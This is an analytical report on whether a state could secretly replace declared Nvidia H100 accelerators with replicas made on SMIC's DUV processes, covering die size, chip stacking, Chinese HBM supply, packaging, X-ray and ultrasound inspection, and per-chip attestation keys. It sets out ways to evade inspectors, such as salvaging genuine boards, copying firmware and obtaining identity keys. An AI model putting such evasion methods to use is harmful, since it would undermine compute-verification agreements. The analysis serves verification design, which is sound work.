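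The standard cells have to change too, because they sit in rows of fixed height and a cell drawn for one process doesn't fit the rows of another. On N6, designers can use cells with two fins per transistor or larger cells with three, which deliver more current and suit the most time-critical signals. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030. If SMIC has no stronger cells, engineers would have to speed up slow parts of an H100 replica in other ways, such as by adding cells, which takes up area.

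Moving the cells and wires changes every delay in the chip. A signal that leaves one storage circuit on one clock tick has to reach the next circuit before the following tick, less than a billionth of a second later. If some signals arrive late, the operator can slow the clock. But a signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next circuit hasn't finished storing, and slowing the clock doesn't fix that. The engineers have to find these faults before manufacture. They also have to redesign the memory interfaces and high-speed links, largely by hand.

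Huawei has made a similar move with its own products. TSMC manufactured Huawei's Kirin 9000 phone processor on N5, the first of TSMC's 5-nanometre processes, until export controls ended production in late 2020. The successor, the Kirin 9000s, came out in late 2023 on SMIC's N+2 process. Huawei had all the files for the first chip but still changed the design. Among other changes, it cut the block for AI calculations from three cores to two, probably to save area, according to Ahmad and Wagner. The three years between the end of TSMC's production and the new chip's release also include the time SMIC needed to get N+2 ready, so they are only a loose guide to how long a redesign takes.

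### Design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip, because billions of transistors are too many to place by hand. The software turns a description of the logic into cells, places them, routes the wires, checks the layout against the design rules and calculates whether each signal arrives in time. The factory supplies a process design kit, a set of files that describe its transistors, wires and rules to the software. SMIC can provide the kit, but the leading software comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence.

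The United States restricted exports of EDA software for advanced chips in 2022. In 2025 it imposed much broader limits, then lifted them less than two months later in a trade deal over rare earths. Huawei still can't buy the software because the company is on a US trade blacklist. But it has shipped several phone processors made on N+2 and N+3, which suggests that its own tools can handle a chip of about 140 square millimetres. An H100 has almost six times that area, although much of it is repeated blocks that engineers can lay out once and copy.

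Ahmad and Wagner don't think the Chinese tools can replace everything Synopsys and Cadence sell, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chip executives have been unusually frank in complaining that the country's efforts to replace foreign tools are fragmented. The lack of full replacements would slow a replica project but probably not stop it. Software is much easier to steal than a lithography machine, and a state prepared to copy Nvidia's chip would probably also use Synopsys's software without a licence.

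### How fine SMIC's processes are

Two dimensions largely determine how densely a factory can pack logic. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next along a row of cells, and the cell height is the height of the row. The density figures below are for perfectly packed cells in a standard mix of 60 per cent simple logic gates and 40 per cent storage circuits.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Possible SMIC N+4 |
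|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | About 63 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 | 198 |
| Lowest wires, pitch (nm) | About 40 | 32.5 | About 40 | Not given |
| Million transistors per mm² | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.8 |

The figures for N+3 and N6 come from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of two phone chips. N+4 is hypothetical. It represents their estimate of what SMIC could reach next without EUV, with a density similar to that of TSMC's N5. They give N+2's cell height directly, and the other N+2 figures are calculated from the percentages by which N+3 improved on it. In their numbers, density is inversely proportional to gate pitch times cell height, which gives N+2 about 93 million transistors per square millimetre if it packs its cells the same way as N+3.

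SMIC has thus slightly overtaken TSMC's N6 process using only DUV machines, although TSMC can use EUV for N6. The 32.5-nanometre wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop chips, but they are only short connections inside cells, and SMIC needs quadruple patterning to make them. Each extra step adds a risk of misaligning a layer. heise reports an alignment accuracy of 1.6 nanometres for a machine that ASML is still allowed to sell to China, compared with less than one nanometre for ASML's latest DUV model.

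TechInsights, a Canadian competitor of SemiAnalysis, separately took apart the same processor. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concludes that N+3 is a development of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology and "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Its later reconstruction of the manufacturing steps, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, repeats this finding. TechInsights sells the detailed measurements only to subscribers, so outsiders can't compare the two laboratories' numbers. But the two companies agree on the ranking, even though they have every reason to correct each other.

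### Would the die fit?

The H100 has an average density of 98.3 million transistors per square millimetre. Real chips stay well below the peak density of their process because they need room for wiring, interfaces and cells larger than the minimum. If TSMC's 5-nanometre peak is 137.8 million, the figure for the supposedly equivalent N+4, the H100 reaches about 71 per cent of it. A redesign that packed its transistors equally well on a process with a peak of *D* million per square millimetre would have an area, in square millimetres, of

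80,000 / (0.713 × *D*).

By this estimate, the die would measure about 989 square millimetres on N+3, 1,200 on N+2 and 1,040 on TSMC's own N6. All three exceed the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres.

The N+3 die would fit within the limit only if the estimate of its size were far too high. Engineers would have to reach 82 per cent of N+3's peak density, whereas Nvidia reached 71 per cent on a process that is easier to design for. Circuits that drive external connections hardly shrink from one process to the next, so they would not grow much on N+3. But if they made up a fifth of the H100, the replica would still need about 950 square millimetres, and they would have to make up three-quarters of the H100 for the replica to fit. Nvidia's customised 4N may also be denser than plain N5, in which case the estimate is too low.

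On-chip memory needs a separate check because recent processes have shrunk it much less than logic. Memory cells have their own design rules, which engineers have already made as tight as they can, and a cell's transistors must stay well matched or it will lose its contents. Ahmad and Wagner estimate the densest memory cell on N+3 at 0.026 square micrometres, while TSMC announced one of 0.021 for its 5-nanometre process in 2019. The SMIC cell is about 24 per cent larger, close to the 22 per cent assumed for the whole die, so memory barely changes the result. N+2's cells are unusually large, so the estimate for N+2 may be slightly low.

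A replica die that only had to compute could be as large as 858 square millimetres. If it also had to pass inspection with the cooler removed, it would have to match the original's 814 square millimetres. If the dies were square, the larger one would be about three-quarters of a millimetre longer on each side, which an inspector could measure with callipers.

### Two dies, fewer units or a stack

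The simplest solution is to divide the circuit between two dies of roughly 500 square millimetres each and join them inside the package. Nvidia joins two large dies this way in Blackwell, the generation after the H100. But signals between the two halves would have to cross a link, which adds delay, uses more energy and takes up die area. An inspector would also only have to remove the cooler to see two processor dies instead of the H100's one.

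The replica could fit on one die if it left out some of the 144 streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the die they occupy. If they occupy 60 per cent, the N+3 version would have room for about 112 within the reticle limit and about 101 within the original die's outline. The SXM5 version of the H100 uses 132, so a replica of it would be too slow unless its clock ran at least 18 per cent faster. The PCIe version uses only 114, nearly matched by the 112 that would fit within the reticle limit.

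That die would have no spare multiprocessors, however, so a single defective one would leave it with too few, and yield is a problem on such a large die even with spares. The missing multiprocessors would also be easy to see under a microscope, because every genuine H100 die contains all 144.

Stacking two dies is more promising for a cheating state, because the stack can look like one die from above. Huawei launched its first stacked processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in autumn 2026 and calls the stacking design LogicFolding. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a compute die made on N+3 and bonded to a second die made on N+2, although neither Huawei nor its foundry has confirmed the processes. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8 per cent of that die's usable area.

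*Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei claims a 55 per cent rise in transistor density on the same process. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the density at about 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the previous chip and 238 million for the new one. Huawei's figure for the new chip counts the transistors on both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both layers, the new chip has about 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than the previous, flat chip. Stacking therefore makes the chip smaller as seen from above but uses more silicon for the same number of transistors.

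The relevant measure for a replica is the die's area seen from above. If Huawei's gain applied to the H100, the N+3 version would cover about 640 square millimetres instead of 989. It would fit within the original outline with room to spare, so the designers could space the circuits more loosely.

The gain may well not carry over. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits, so it is unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked. In Bùi's somewhat more favourable account, each major block extends across both dies, but the fastest processor core still has most of its arithmetic on one die and its caches on the other. The H100's 50-megabyte main cache would occupy only about 16 square millimetres at the density of the Kirin 9030's largest cache, so moving it to a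 second layer would free little space. The designers would have to split the multiprocessors between layers instead. Software for this is immature, though researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype.

Heat is another difficulty. A phone processor uses a few watts and an H100 up to 700, and heat from the die further from the cooler has to pass through the other one. The bonding method can also waste good dies. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* explains that Huawei bonds whole wafers because export controls restrict the machines for this less than those that place individual dies. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't pick out the good dies first, so a bad die on either wafer ruins the pair.

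A stack of two dies could pass a visual inspection that two dies side by side would fail. A laboratory teardown would reveal the difference, because a cross-section would show two layers of transistors with a bonded joint between them, while the H100's processor has one layer.

### More power at the same clock speed

The power that logic uses in switching is roughly *aCV*²*f*, where *a* is the share of circuits that switch in each clock cycle, *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the gates and wires take up per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. A replica that has to match the original's speed with the same circuit must keep the same *a* and *f*, but the older process raises *C* and *V*.

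Capacitance rises because the transistors are larger and the wires longer. A flat die with 22 per cent more area has wires about 10 per cent longer on average. Voltage rises because a transistor that drives less current needs a higher voltage to switch in the same time, and switching power increases with the square of the voltage. In TechSoda's account of Huawei's tests, stacking allowed the voltage to fall from 1.1 to 0.9 volts at the same performance. That alone would cut switching power by a third. A process that needed 1.1 volts would use about 50 per cent more switching power than one that needed 0.9.

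Comparisons of finished chips support the same conclusion, but they reflect differences in design as well as process. Apple's M1 of 2020, made on TSMC's N5, has a fast core that uses about as much power as the Kirin 9030's, roughly 4.5 watts. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the M1's core does 35 per cent more work per clock tick and 57 per cent more work overall, which implies a clock about 16 per cent faster. Better design explains the extra work per tick, and the process probably explains much of the faster clock. An inspector could measure an H100 replica's extra power use at the socket.

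### A denser process without EUV

N+4 would solve the area problem. At 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, the replica would be the same size as the original, 814 square millimetres. If SMIC achieved only about 131 million, the replica would still fit within the reticle limit.

Ahmad and Wagner consider each step towards N+4 plausible by itself. SMIC would have to reduce the number of wires that fit across a cell from five to four, bring the gates closer together and use quadruple patterning for at least one more wiring layer, and probably two. Because these difficulties add up, Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did and to leave less room for error. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that SMIC has been attempting a 5-nanometre process, apparently without a workable yield. Beyond N+4, Ahmad and Wagner sketch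 an N+5 with 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre and some of the wiring on the back of the chip. An H100 replica would then fit easily, but anyone who cut it open would find wires on the back, which the original doesn't have.

New Chinese DUV machines would improve density less than news coverage suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the Shanghai company Aishengna leads domestic production, with deliveries planned for 2026. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports plans for about twenty in 2027.

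The best-documented Chinese DUV machine, from the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng, is comparable to a 2008 ASML machine designed for 32-nanometre chips. TrendForce cites a forecast by the bank UBS that China will produce DUV machines of this type in high volume in two to five years. AI Futures Project doesn't expect machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips to enter large-scale use until the mid-2030s. The two forecasts are compatible because a factory can use many such machines for the coarser layers long before they are good enough for the finest ones. These machines would help SMIC make more wafers and depend less on imports, but they would not make N+3 denser.

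### A Chinese EUV machine

China has a machine that produces EUV light. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype that fills a factory floor in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. It had not yet produced working chips, according to TrendForce's summary in September 2026. The government wants the first working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

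In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented a separate EUV light source, with 90 per cent of its components made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of 15 watts and puts mass production three to five years away. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. They doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years, and UBS agrees. AI Futures Project puts large-scale commercial production at 2037 to 2044, based on a comparison of the prototype with ASML's history.

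These forecasts are for commercially viable machines, which a state making replicas doesn't need. A standard wafer has room for about sixty dies of the H100's size, so a thousand replicas would take 17 wafers if every die worked and a few hundred if only one in twenty did. A weak light source mainly slows exposure. At 15 watts, a machine would take about 17 times as long per wafer as at 250 watts, which would be too slow for a commercial factory but might be tolerable for such a small batch. The relevant date for replicas is therefore when the first working chips are made, in 2028 or 2030 if the project keeps to its plans, rather than when commercial production starts in the late 2030s.

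Even that could come sooner or later than planned. Precise mirrors are still a major obstacle, and Chinese suppliers have barely begun developing the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs. But China can hire ASML's former staff, steal its documents and skip the approaches that ASML tried and abandoned. AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up simulation, software and experiments, but considers the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty.

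With a working EUV machine, SMIC could print lines as fine as TSMC's, but it would still have to develop a process around the machine. If it developed its own process, it would again need a new layout for the H100, and the chip would look different from Nvidia's under a microscope. To use the stolen layout unchanged, SMIC would have to reproduce TSMC's 4N process, including its design rules and transistor behavior. A laboratory would also compare the thickness and material of each layer with those of a reference chip from TSMC.

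## Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A finished die can't run a program until a packaging plant connects it to memory and power. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest component of China's AI chips, and in 2026 it limits how many Huawei can make. Memory for H100 replicas would be easier to supply, because Nvidia designed the H100 around 2022-era memory and a thousand replicas would need only about five thousand stacks.

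### How an H100 package goes together

An HBM stack starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory factory etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer, fills them with copper and grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper shows. The remaining silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half as thick as a sheet of paper. The factory then cuts the wafers into memory dies, stacks them on a base die that communicates with the processor, and joins them with tiny solder bumps. The copper columns, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry signals and power from one die to the next. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of teaching slides, lists eight to twelve memory dies and 1,024 data connections per stack.

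Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, explains that these connections need thousands of wires, packed too densely for a circuit board. The packaging plant therefore bonds the processor die and the stacks side by side to the interposer, usually a plate of silicon with copper wiring and no transistors. It fills the gaps around the solder with resin and mounts the interposer on a substrate, a laminate that spaces the connections further apart. The substrate then goes onto the circuit board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

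TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 SXM in the flesh* describes a photograph showing six memory modules around the die, although the 80-gigabyte version uses only five stacks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU Pictured In All Its Glory* reports that the full design supports six. The sixth position probably holds blank silicon or an inactive stack, which keeps the package flat and supports the cooler. A copier who relied on the published specifications would visibly omit the sixth module.

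The interposer is large but fairly easy to make. If each memory stack covers about 110 square millimetres, the die and six stacks need at least 1,470 square millimetres. That is 1.7 times the reticle limit, so the factory has to print the interposer in more than one exposure and join the patterns. But the wires are far coarser than those on the die, so old lithography machines are good enough.

Making the memory stacks is harder, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If a factory adds each of eight dies successfully 97 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of its stacks will work, but if its success rate per die is 90 per cent, only 43 per cent will. Final assembly is also risky, because a failure can waste a processor die and five good stacks. Silicon and the substrate shrink by different amounts as they cool after soldering, which bends the package and can crack the solder bumps near its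 corners.

### Bandwidth with slower or fewer stacks

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second. It equals the number of stacks, times the connections per stack, times the speed of each connection, divided by 8 to turn bits into bytes. In the 80-gigabyte SXM5 module, each connection carries about 5.2 gigabits per second, so the bandwidth is

5 × 1,024 × 5.23 / 8 ≈ 3,350 gigabytes per second,

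or 3.35 terabytes per second. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, rounds the speed up to 5.3 gigabits. In 2022 NVIDIA announced a bandwidth of only 3 terabytes per second, which matches the 4.8 gigabits per connection listed in a web summary titled *H100 white paper*. An inspector who took the expected value from the launch documents would accept a replica about 8 per cent too slow.

| Memory | Speed per connection (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Share of the SXM5 module's |
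|---|---|---|---|
| Five HBM3 stacks, as shipped | 5.23 | 3.35 | 100% |
| Five HBM3 stacks, launch figures | 4.8 | 3.07 | 92% |
| Four HBM3 stacks | 5.23 | 2.68 | 80% |
| Six HBM2e stacks | 3.2 | 2.46 | 73% |
| Five HBM2e stacks | 3.2 | 2.05 | 61% |

Reading all 80 gigabytes once takes 24 milliseconds on the shipped module and 39 on five HBM2e stacks. The longer read time slows any program that spends most of its time waiting for memory, including a language model generating text for a single user. An inspector could also measure it directly.

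Five HBM2e stacks would, however, match the memory of the H100's PCIe version, which is also the version that might nearly fit on a single N+3 die. A state that could choose which H100 to imitate would therefore find the PCIe card easier.

Faster memory could make up for a missing stack. Four stacks would match the SXM5 module's bandwidth if each connection ran at about 6.5 gigabits per second, slightly above the 6.4 that the HBM3 standard allows but within the range of its successor, HBM3E. Larger stacks could also add capacity. Five 24-gigabyte stacks would hold 120 gigabytes, and a chip that reported only 80 gigabytes would be an altered replica.

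### Chinese memory in late 2026

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, is China's largest DRAM maker and its best hope for HBM. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that the company had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later described CXMT's HBM3 as still in testing and unlikely to be ready within the year.

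CXMT nevertheless moved on to HBM3E. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), in late October the company expected to begin limited production within two months. Its yield was only 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

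That result is good enough for an H100 replica, though disappointing for a commercial chip designer, because the H100 runs its HBM3 well below the standard's top speed. The Investor cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind the leading producers, but the H100 design is itself four years old.

HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a brief and thinly sourced Hungarian report, appears to put CXMT's yield at 30 per cent for making the dies and 70 per cent for the later steps. Their product, 21 per cent, fits the lower end of Reuters' range. If these figures are right, CXMT loses more memory in the wafer factory than in stacking. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reports that CXMT planned to use SK Hynix's stacking method, which melts the solder in the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with resin.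 SK Hynix supplied HBM3 for the H100, so a CXMT stack made this way might look fairly similar to the H100's in cross-section.

Estimates of volume differ. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts CXMT's HBM capacity at about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these numbers to estimate that CXMT and the smaller company XMC could supply memory for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators in 2026. At four stacks per accelerator, that would be 960,000 stacks. Epoch AI's estimate looks optimistic compared with other reports. Reuters described a company just beginning limited production, and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

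The disagreement matters much more to Huawei than to a state making a small batch of replicas. A thousand replicas need 5,000 working stacks, or 6,250 if a fifth of the packages fail in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's. That is about 0.7 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the year's supply, or less than 7 per cent if the true supply is a tenth of that. A hundred thousand replicas would use two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate, and Huawei could not use those stacks in its own accelerators.

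Another Chinese company, JHICC, makes HBM2e on older equipment. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that JHICC's yields have improved but its output is limited and goes mainly to verification and niche uses. A small batch of PCIe replicas would be one such niche use.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei sells accelerators with memory under its own brand names, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but Downing notes that Huawei has not named the memory's source. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones, than to HBM. In a purported photograph of the accelerator that uses HiBL, the memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. HiZQ is faster, and the Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of it with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. That is more bandwidth than an H100 has, but the specification doesn't show whether the stacks would fit an H100-style package.

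A newer Huawei memory design clearly would not fit in an H100 replica. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes a conference paper, due in February 2027, on a memory stack with 4,096 data connections. Huawei joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper without solder. At the H100's speed, one such stack would deliver as much bandwidth as four HBM3 stacks. A processor die laid out for five separate stacks couldn't connect to it, and a package with one memory module would not look like an H100.

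### Stockpiled and smuggled stacks

The United States tightened its controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had by then accumulated about 13 million foreign 16-gigabyte stacks, most of them HBM2E from Samsung. Five of these stacks provide 80 gigabytes, the amount a PCIe replica needs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, but a state that set aside one stack in every two thousand would still have enough for a thousand replicas.

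SXM5 replicas need HBM3. Chinese chipmakers now also seek it through unofficial channels, where Reuters' sources say it can cost several times the normal price. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled memory. At that rate, the 6,250 stacks would cost $1.5 million, and at five times the rate they would cost $7.5 million. A government could afford this, but each purchase adds people who know about it. Foreign stacks would be harder than CXMT's to tell from the originals, especially if they came from SK Hynix.

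Export controls on machinery affect some chip-stacking steps much more than others. According to Epoch AI's survey of the tools involved, the United States restricts the machines that fill TSVs with metal and some of those that etch the holes. The machines for cutting wafers, aligning them and bonding dies are mostly unrestricted. Chinese companies, including Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are also developing their own tools for assembling HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

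### Packaging plants

China is much stronger in packaging than in lithography. Foreign and domestic chip companies have outsourced assembly to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and Chinese firms are now investing in the more demanding methods that AI chips need. JCET plans to build a $1.15 billion plant in Shanghai (Shen, 2026, *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*), and SJ Semiconductor has started a $1.5 billion 3DIC project in the same city (Li, 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*). Smaller packaging houses and start-ups are also moving into advanced packaging (Li, 2026, *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*).

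New buildings are weak evidence of yield. Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, sees packaging and testing as the next bottleneck. Huawei's existing products are better evidence. Its Ascend 910C combines two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each with 128 gigabytes of HBM, which means eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025. An H100 package has one larger die and fewer stacks, so a supply chain that can assemble the 910C should be able to assemble an H100 replica at an acceptable yield.

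Matching the original's appearance takes additional work, because the substrate, the metal frame and the small components around the silicon must have the right size, colour and position. This is not difficult for a chip-packaging company that has a real H100 to measure.

### Parts from genuine chips

The state could also take some parts from real H100s. Accelerators fail regularly in large data centres, and a broken one still has an authentic circuit board, connectors, power components, frame and labels. A replica package on such a board would match the original's markings and weight almost automatically. An inspector who only took off the cooler would see mostly authentic parts.

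The number of chips that break limits the supply of salvaged boards. If 5 per cent of 10,000 declared chips failed each year, the state would have 500 boards a year to work with. An agreement could close this source by requiring the state to report every failure and hand over the remains, including the board.

A state could take the board from even a working H100 without permanently losing the chip's computing power. Inspectors would not see the hidden site, so the genuine package could run there on a plain board of the state's own design. Moving such a large package risks damaging it, and the new board would have to supply up to 700 watts and very fast data links, but these are ordinary engineering problems for a country that builds its own AI servers.

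Memory is different because the processor can't work without it. If the state moved five memory stacks from a genuine H100 to a replica, the genuine die would be unusable, which would defeat the purpose of freeing a working chip. The state could fit the genuine die with new stacks, but if it had suitable stacks to spare, it could have put them in the replica and left the original alone.

H100s with a failed processor and working memory are an exception, since the state could remove their stacks without losing any computing power. But resin surrounds the solder under each stack, and the dies are thin and brittle, so removal would probably ruin many stacks. The state would also need enough of these failed chips to make the effort worthwhile.

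### What X-rays and ultrasound reveal

An inspector can learn a good deal about a package by X-raying it unopened. X-rays pass through silicon much more easily than through solder and copper, so the image shows mainly the metal. This includes the pattern of bumps under the die, the extent of the interposer's wiring and the number of modules that contain TSVs. The sixth module of an H100 would therefore look different from the other five if it were blank silicon.

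A single X-ray image shows all the layers overlapping. Computed tomography (CT) separates them by combining images from many angles, which lets the inspector count the dies in a memory stack. CT works less well on wide, flat objects because, from some angles, the X-rays must cross the full length of the package.

Resolution depends on how much of the package the image covers. With a detector 3,000 pixels wide, an image of a package 60 millimetres across has 20-micrometre pixels. That is fine enough to show the solder bumps under the interposer, which are around 100 micrometres wide, but too coarse to show the through-silicon vias (TSVs). A close-up of an area 6 millimetres across would have 2-micrometre pixels and could show the TSVs.

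X-rays can also help identify the maker of the memory. Ahmad and Wagner used CT to infer the dimensions of the memory dies in a Huawei phone and found that their density matched CXMT's fourth-generation process. The package already carried a CXMT part number, so the scan only confirmed the maker. Still, the same measurement could expose CXMT memory in a supposed H100. The inspector would need reference chips with stacks from every supplier Nvidia used, since genuine H100s may differ.

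An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound through water into the package and records the echoes from boundaries between materials. It shows the outlines of dies and is especially good at finding gaps and poorly bonded areas, because almost no sound crosses air. A replica from a new production line might have more of these flaws than a genuine chip, but genuine chips can have them too, particularly after years of heating and cooling. In a tall memory stack the echoes overlap, so X-rays are better for counting layers.

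These methods could also detect the stacked processor that looks like a single die from above, because its lower die needs thousands of TSVs and the H100's processor die has none. CT would have to distinguish those TSVs from the ones in the interposer just below.

Neither method shows the transistors. A state can X-ray its own H100s and copy what it sees, including the bumps, which are thousands of times wider than the finest wires on the die. If it put a single die of the right size on a copied interposer, with foreign memory of the right type, the package could look genuine in every image.

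## Firmware, keys and proof of identity

The H100 can identify itself cryptographically. This check depends on a secret number that differs from chip to chip, not on how well a factory has copied the die or the package. A replica also needs firmware to run any program, but firmware is much easier to copy than the secret number.

### From power-on to a signed report

Digital signatures use pairs of numbers called keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The H100 uses signatures to check that its firmware came from Nvidia and to show that the chip itself did too.

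When the chip powers on, it first runs boot code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code and the circuits around it form the root of trust, so called because every later check depends on them. They load firmware only if it carries Nvidia's signature, a procedure called secure boot. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia's white paper on the chip's security, adds that the hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

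Each chip's identity key is a separate private key. Nvidia burns it during manufacture into fuses, tiny links on the die that hold their setting permanently. According to Nertney, the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a chip it made.

To check a chip, the inspector's software sends it a challenge, a random number of at least 128 bits. The chip combines the challenge with its measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and some of its settings, and signs the result. For this it uses a second key, which it regenerates at every full reset and certifies with its identity key. The software that checks the reply, called the verifier, confirms that

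- the certificates lead back to Nvidia, and Nvidia has not revoked any of them;
- the signature matches the certified key;
- the reply contains the challenge that the inspector sent;
- the measurements match the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver.

The challenge prevents a cheat from replaying an old reply. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit numbers, so even a state that had recorded a billion replies from a genuine chip would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of holding the right one.

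Nvidia runs an online verifier. An inspector can use a local verifier at a site without an internet connection, but Nertney warns that its list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

### Why a perfect copy of the circuit lacks the key

A factory prints every die of a given model from the same masks, so the masks can't contain anything that differs between two H100s. Nvidia adds the identity key to each chip separately. Design files, whether a state stole them or recovered them from finished chips, would show the location of the fuses that hold the key, but not what any chip's key is. The state would itself have to give each replica an identity.

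The state could generate a new key pair for the replica, which would then sign challenges correctly but have no certificate from Nvidia for its public key. The state could instead copy a genuine H100's certificate, which is not secret, but the replica would lack the matching private key, so the verifier would reject its signature.

| Step | Genuine H100 | Perfect copy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
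| Start-up | Runs firmware signed by Nvidia | Can run the same firmware |
| Measurements | Match Nvidia's published values | Can match them too |
| Certificate | Belongs to the chip's own key | Missing, or belongs to another chip's key |
| Reply to the challenge | Signed with the certified key | Signed with an uncertified key |

Calculating the private key from the public one is not a realistic alternative. The H100's identity key is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a publicly known curve. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in a fraction of a second, but the best published methods for conventional computers need about 2^192 steps to calculate *d* from *Q*. A thousand H100s would take about 2 × 10^32 years if each completed 10^15 steps a second. A large enough quantum computer could do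 it much faster.

The expected measurements are also public. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page from the internet standards body IETF, describes a public service from which anyone can download Nvidia's reference values, including those for the H100's family of dies. A replica could be built to report these values whatever firmware it was running, so the signature is the inspector's only reason to believe the report.

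A chip factory therefore doesn't help a state pass this check. The state would have to obtain private keys from genuine chips. Each chip has its own key, so a thousand replicas with separate identities would need a thousand keys. If the state gave several replicas the same key, an inspector could find the duplicates by comparing the replies from different machines.

The state would also have to obtain each key without ruining the chip that held it. Otherwise the swap would not free a genuine chip, and the state could make up for the loss only by altering the replica to have more computing power than the original.

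A serial number offers no such protection, because a replica can carry or report the same one. Scher and Thiergart describe basic serial numbers as "not adversarially robust". Inspectors could still use them for record-keeping, for example to look up the certificate a particular chip should have.

### Copying Nvidia's firmware

A state that owns H100s already has their firmware. Some of it is stored in a memory chip on the circuit board, and some comes with Nvidia's driver, the software the host computer uses to control the accelerator. Nvidia's signature on the firmware stops a genuine H100 from running an altered version, but another chip can still run an unaltered copy. The maker of a replica also controls the replica's boot code, and so can decide what firmware the replica accepts.

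Encryption is a greater obstacle. Nertney reports that Nvidia began encrypting its firmware, starting with the T4, an accelerator from 2018, to make it harder for attackers to search for weaknesses. If the H100's firmware is also encrypted, the state would need a way to decrypt it before a replica could run it.

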